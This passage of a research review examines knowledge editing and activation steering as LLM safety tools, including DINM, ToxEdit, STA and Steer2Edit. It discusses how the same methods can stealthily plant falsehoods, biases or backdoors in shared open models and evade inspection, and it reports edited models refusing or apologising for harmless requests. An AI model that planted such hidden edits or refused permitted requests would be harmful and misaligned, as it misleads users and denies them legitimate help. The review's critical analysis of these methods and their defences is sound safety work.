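Wang and colleagues compared DINM with two forms of alignment training, SFT and DPO, on a separate test set. DINM used one example, while SFT and DPO used SafeEdit's training set of 4,050. On Mistral, the average defence rate was 97.12% for DINM, 93.70% for DPO and 87.53% for SFT. On Llama 2, the rates in the main results were 92.20% for DINM, 84.20% for DPO and 81.30% for SFT.

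DINM's lead on Llama 2 depends heavily on which example the developer picks. The paper's appendix lists three runs, at 84.32%, 87.53% and 92.84%, which average 88.23%, and the weakest only ties with DPO. On Mistral, DPO and SFT cut TriviaQA accuracy from 51.24% to 6.12% and 10.25% respectively. Well-run alignment training should not do that much damage, so these were probably poor baselines. If they also ran without DINM's added instruction, the comparison favours DINM even more.

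Wang and colleagues then asked whether DINM removes harmful tendencies or only hides them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on toxic internet comments and used it to score the weights in the layer that DINM edits. SFT and DPO left the toxicity of these weights almost unchanged but altered their inputs. DINM left the inputs unchanged and lowered the measured toxicity by 2.72%. The researchers conclude that SFT and DPO bypass the toxic region, while DINM partly erases it.

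They call this explanation hypothetical, and there is little evidence for it. Half of the finding follows from DINM's design, which freezes everything before the edited matrix, so the signals into it cannot change for a given text. The other half is that toxicity drops very little given how much the behaviour changes, which suggests that the edit works mainly by making apologies more likely.

### Later tests on newer models

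In *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), Lu, Zhou and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers to harmless requests match its answers before the edit, which SafeEdit did not measure. After DINM, Llama 3 8B reached 99.40% on generalized defence but only 3.92 out of 100 on this new measure. Asked what to eat when sick, it apologised over and over. Its question-answering score fell only from 64.83 to 62.98, so Wang and colleagues' tests for side effects would have missed almost all of this damage. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions preserved its harmless answers better, scoring 66.16, but reached only 73.95% on generalized defence. Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their findings are consistent with the refusals and repetition that DINM's developers had reported.

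In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DINM on six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, without proposing a rival method. They found that many responses classified as safe were strings such as "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier passes because they contain nothing harmful. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but such strings.

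In that first test, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times higher for Mistral than the one DINM's developers had used for that model. Dong and colleagues also tried gentler settings, but found a trade-off on most models, with weak edits leaving many unsafe answers and strong ones causing repetition.

The exception was Qwen2-7B, where DINM worked well. Human judges rated 88 of 100 responses to English attacks unsafe before editing and 3 afterwards, and the edited model's responses were not noticeably repetitive. Edits made in English also protected this model in Chinese, though on most of the other models protection did not carry over well between languages.

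Dong and colleagues also applied ten safety edits in a row. Only Llama 2 7B improved steadily. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B began producing repetitive text, Ministral 8B gave more unsafe answers, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after eight edits. DINM can therefore work on a particular model with careful tuning, but a developer could not rely on it for a new model or for a series of corrections.

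### Why the two kinds of edit fail in opposite directions

Factual edits often fail to change the answers to related questions, while safety edits can make a model refuse harmless ones. This is largely because different things trigger them. A ROME edit takes effect when a particular subject passes through a particular layer, so it misses questions that bring up the subject in another way. DINM changes a matrix that processes every prompt and trains it towards an apology, with almost nothing to limit which prompts get one.

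Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, supports this explanation. It keeps the original matrix alongside an edited copy, and a small classifier uses the model's internal state to detect harmful requests and send only those through the copy. On Llama 3 8B, ToxEdit scored 98.55% on generalized defence and 95.36 on harmless requests. Without the classifier, the score for harmless requests fell to 6.71, close to DINM's. The method's selectivity therefore came from the classifier, which was trained on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, rather than from the edit. With a different training set of 1,000 prompts, the score for harmless requests was about 65.

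Factual edits can also overreach when a method makes them generalize further. Gao and colleagues report that their models occasionally applied a new fact where it did not belong. The version that scored 89.0% on multi-step questions was 83.3% accurate on neighbouring facts, down from 96.5% before editing.

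## Misuse and the case for combining safeguards

An attacker can insert false facts into a model or weaken its refusals with the same techniques used to correct facts and teach models to refuse. Zhang's group acknowledges this risk, but most of the evidence comes from other researchers.

### What Zhang's group says about misuse

In their 2024 tutorial outline, Zhang and colleagues warn that misapplied editing "could cause models to produce harmful or inappropriate content", and they ask for ethical guidelines and robust safeguards against misuse. The warning is four sentences long and doesn't mention misinformation. The broader impacts section of the group's 2024 survey doesn't mention misuse, but elsewhere in the survey they note that researchers had used editing to plant backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

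The group's later papers are more specific. In the EasyEdit2 paper, Ziwen Xu and colleagues tell users that safety measures should guide any steering, and cite two outside studies on the harm that editing can do. In one of their own examples, a Gemma 2 model refuses to help with arson, then agrees after steering. They say they chose to show a safe model becoming unsafe because most current models are already aligned.

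The clearest reference to misinformation is in *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), with Zhang as a corresponding author. They say people could use such methods to manipulate users, amplify biased views or generate "persuasive yet misleading content", and recommend human oversight and monitoring.

### Planted falsehoods and prejudices

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, measured how well editing can plant false claims and prejudices in five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jia-Chen Gu co-wrote both this study and Zhang's survey, so the study is not wholly independent of Zhang's group.

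Some of the false claims concerned everyday subjects such as vaccines, and others used rare technical terms. Before editing, the models gave the false answers at most 5% of the time. Editing the models' weights raised this to an average of 67% for the everyday claims and 58% for the technical ones. As with corrections, the edits worked less well when the question used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines", and the averages fell to about 50% and 24%.

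After a single edit with a prejudiced sentence about gender, Llama 3 8B also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues call this effect catastrophic, but their measure may exaggerate it. They count an answer as biased whenever the model picks one of the people in a question instead of replying that it cannot tell. An edit that teaches the model to pick someone could therefore raise the bias score partly by making guesses more likely.

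These edits barely affected general ability. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B scored 35.81% before editing, between 35.20% and 36.56% after harmful edits, and between 33.92% and 36.64% after edits that corrected errors. A user could not tell the three cases apart from these scores alone. The arithmetic results are less reliable because the reported 99.60% for the unedited model is implausibly high for a model its size. Chen and colleagues measured these scores after one edit at a time, and many edits in a row can cause far more obvious damage.

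### Why open model sharing is exposed

Anyone can download an open model, change it and upload the result under a new name. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that hosting platforms do not check whether a modified model came from the training its publisher describes. In their example, someone publishes a model that summarizes news well but contains edits that favour a political view. Users who notice a strange answer will probably dismiss it as an ordinary AI mistake.

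The harm can also reach people who never use the model, such as readers of an article that a journalist wrote with its help. Youssef and colleagues consider these people highly vulnerable because they may not know a model was involved. The researchers also name EasyEdit as one of the free libraries that let people with limited programming skills edit models.

Their review of earlier experiments also describes simulated groups of AI agents in which false claims spread from edited models to unedited ones. In another experiment, planting one unethical response made a model more likely to give unethical responses on other topics. Similarly, a DINM edit against one category of harm also protected against the others.

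Youssef and colleagues answer three objections:

- Editing can ruin a model, which would give an attacker away. They reply that researchers have already fixed many of these side effects.
- Most people use closed models such as ChatGPT. They reply that journalists and organizations concerned about privacy often prefer models they can run themselves, and that employees could tamper with closed models.
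- Unedited models already contain errors and biases. They reply that edits can be more targeted, so tests that look for systematic patterns may miss them.

The last reply is only partly convincing. As Chen and colleagues note, earlier research had shown that ordinary fine-tuning easily undoes a model's safety training. Editing adds little for someone who only wants to undo that training, but it is more useful for planting one specific claim while leaving everything else unchanged. Both papers rely on experiments and scenarios, and neither documents a real attack of this kind.

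### Why a cleaner edit is harder to detect

A good edit changes the intended answers and nothing else, which is also what someone planting a falsehood wants. Youssef and colleagues call an edit stealthy if it preserves unrelated knowledge and general ability, which developers of editing methods also measure as signs of success. Work on reducing side effects therefore helps attackers as well as developers. ENCORE and REVIVE, which preserve general ability through thousands of edits, would presumably do the same for malicious edits. The overconfidence that some methods cause might help an inspector find edited facts, but ENCORE would probably weaken that clue.

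However, inspectors can also look inside the model. Youssef and colleagues describe classifiers that use a model's internal states and output probabilities to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. They also describe later work that separates harmless edits from malicious ones. Chen and colleagues found these two kinds of edit hard to tell apart, but they compared only benchmark scores, so their conclusion applies more to ordinary users than to specialists with access to the weights.

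The table lists the defences that Youssef and colleagues review or propose.

| Defence | Purpose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for edited facts | Flag answers that come from an edit | They need training examples and a list of questions to check, and they miss more edits by some methods |
| Reversal | Recover the model's original answers | Tested only on edits made through the prompt |
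| Inspection of the weights | Show whether someone edited a model, and which facts | Still a goal for research |
| Verified updates | Confirm that a model came from the stated training | Hosting platforms do not do this |
| Private key | Make a model stop working properly if someone edits it without the key | Only an idea, and probably hard to build |
| Declaration badge | Reward publishers who disclose their edits | Voluntary, so an attacker can ignore it or lie |

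For now, the simplest protection is to download a model from its original developer and check that the file matches the published version. This does not help people who need a specialized version from someone else. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a hidden edit would be hard to find by comparing the specialized version with the original.

### Where editing fits among other safeguards

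Zhang presents editing as one safeguard among several. In the conclusion of the 2024 survey, which Zhang drafted, Zhang and colleagues write that responsible models will probably need "a combined approach that includes knowledge editing", along with more openness and stronger security and accountability.

They do not explain what each part would involve. Openness about how a model was changed would benefit users, but open access to models and editing tools also helps attackers. Accountability depends on tracing who made a change, so it would need something like the verified updates that Youssef and colleagues propose.

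The survey's section on bias, which Yunzhi Yao drafted, is more concrete. It says that editing can address some biases, but that those built into the training data are more persistent and also require careful data selection and attention to the model's architecture. Zhang later co-wrote a paper on BiasEdit, an editing method for removing stereotypes. Its abstract, on the ACL Anthology page for *Ningyu Zhang*, reports little to no effect on general capabilities. The tests used standard collections of stereotyped sentences, so they don't show whether editing can remove bias that runs through the training data.

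The survey's list of safeguards does not mention alignment training, and some passages suggest that editing could take over part of its work. Zhang's conclusion refers to a "shift from traditional fine-tuning to knowledge editing", and the section on toxicity presents editing as an alternative to fine-tuning on harmless examples, which it describes as costly and easy to disrupt. One could still summarize Zhang's position by saying that editing complements alignment training rather than replaces it, but those are not Zhang's words.

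The group's paper on DINM supports using editing either in place of other alignment methods or alongside them. It presents DINM as a rival to DPO and reports better protection from a single example. But one of the two models in the comparison, Llama 2 7B Chat, had already been through RLHF, so the results for that model show how well DINM works as an additional repair, but not whether it could replace the original alignment training. ToxEdit's reliance on a trained classifier also favours combining safeguards.

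### The group's move to steering

By 2025, Zhang's group was also working on steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs:

ĥ = h + λv.

Here h is the original state at some layer, v is a direction associated with the desired behaviour, and λ sets the strength. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), one of the simplest methods, v is the difference between the model's states for safe and unsafe answers.

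EasyEdit2 lets users adjust the strength of its changes, whereas EasyEdit's changes are fixed. In tests by Ziwen Xu and colleagues, CAA raised the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier accepted from 58.29% to 64.72% on Gemma 2 9B and from 58.38% to 66.88% on Qwen2.5 7B. They warn that increasing the strength does not consistently improve results and can make the model unstable.

Removing the vector restores the original model, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove it, so steering is less durable than a weight edit. The misuse risk also differs, because a steering vector is not stored in the model's weights and does not spread when they are shared. However, a company that runs a chatbot could apply one without telling its users.

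In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make steering more precise. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. STA selects features that are both stronger and more frequent in safe answers than in unsafe ones, then builds the steering vector from them.

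In the table, safety is the average share of safe responses on two datasets, including SafeEdit. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from the earlier tests, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | Safety (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | None | 83.89 | 72.06 | 75.66 |
| | CAA | 95.12 | 70.77 | 75.21 |
| | STA | 97.56 | 70.27 | 71.65 |
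| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.08 | 58.10 | 43.97 |
| | CAA | 70.74 | 57.64 | 44.35 |
| | STA | 72.23 | 58.29 | 39.35 |

Wang and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but they rely on an average that mixes the two benchmarks with a fluency score of around 4 or 5, which makes any loss look smaller. Compared with CAA, the more precise STA gained 2.4 points of safety on Gemma and 1.5 on Llama, but lost 3.6 and 5.0 points on mathematics. Most of the safety gain came from steering itself, which clearly beat safety prompts. The best prompt reached only 88.58% on the same Gemma model.

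### The trade-off between control and usefulness

In their 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues found that this cost is not limited to steering. They treat fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one operation. Part of a layer normally multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants b. With an intervention of strength m, the output becomes

(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb).

Fine-tuning one matrix can change both W and b. LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b.

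To measure the effects, they use pairs of opposite answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

- preference = log(P₊ ÷ P₋);
- utility = log((P₊ + P₋) ÷ (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

If P₊ is 0.06 and P₋ is 0.02, preference is 1.10 and utility is −2.44. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.20 but utility falls to −4.60. The positive review is now more likely relative to the negative one, but the model is less likely to write either.

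All three methods produced similar curves on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Preference rose steadily at first, then levelled off, while utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as the intervention became stronger. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push the model's internal states outside the range it learned to handle. Their formula fits the curves closely, but it has so many adjustable parameters that the fit is only weak support for this explanation.

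They also propose a training objective, SPLIT, that rewards the desired preference while keeping both answers likely. On Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of control, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier steering method. They do not claim that it removes the trade-off. They say that safety-critical content remains largely unexplored, and they did not test ROME, MEMIT or DINM. The paper's results make a similar trade-off likely for safety edits but do not demonstrate it.

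*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that, in tests on behaviours such as power-seeking, CAA cut a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's GSM8K score from 79.0 to 16.8. Wang and colleagues had found a loss of less than one point with CAA on a similar model, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the steering strength.

### Turning steering back into an edit

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into a permanent change to the weights. It estimates how much each attention head and feed-forward neuron contributes to a behaviour such as refusal. It then strengthens the parts that support the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it and leaves most of the rest alone.

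They measured safety as the share of attack prompts that the model refused, and utility as average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Version | Safety (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Original | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| | Steering, moderate strength | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Original | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| | Steering, moderate strength | 85.4 | 76.0 |
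| | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

On Llama 2 70B, Steer2Edit made the model much safer but reduced its utility by almost a third. Its mathematics score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Most developers would probably not accept that loss in a general assistant. Sun and colleagues generally chose settings by their safety scores, so a gentler setting might have preserved more utility.

On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model that handles both images and text, safety rose by 24 points and utility fell by less than one point. A large gain in safety therefore does not always require a large loss of utility, but developers have to measure the loss on each model.

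These utility scores do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which Sun and colleagues tested separately on Llama 2 7B Chat with about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. The original model already refused 60.1% of them, and the edited one refused 66.4%. With steering at its strongest setting, the model refused 76.0% and was still less safe than the edited one. Steer2Edit was therefore more selective than steering, though it still made an overcautious model slightly more cautious.

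Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could remove safeguards or amplify biases, and that people may redistribute edited models without a clear record of their origin. They recommend testing safety and capabilities broadly, documenting each model's intended use and limits, and possibly restricting access to edits that affect safety. These are some practical ways to act on Zhang's call for security, openness and accountability alongside editing.
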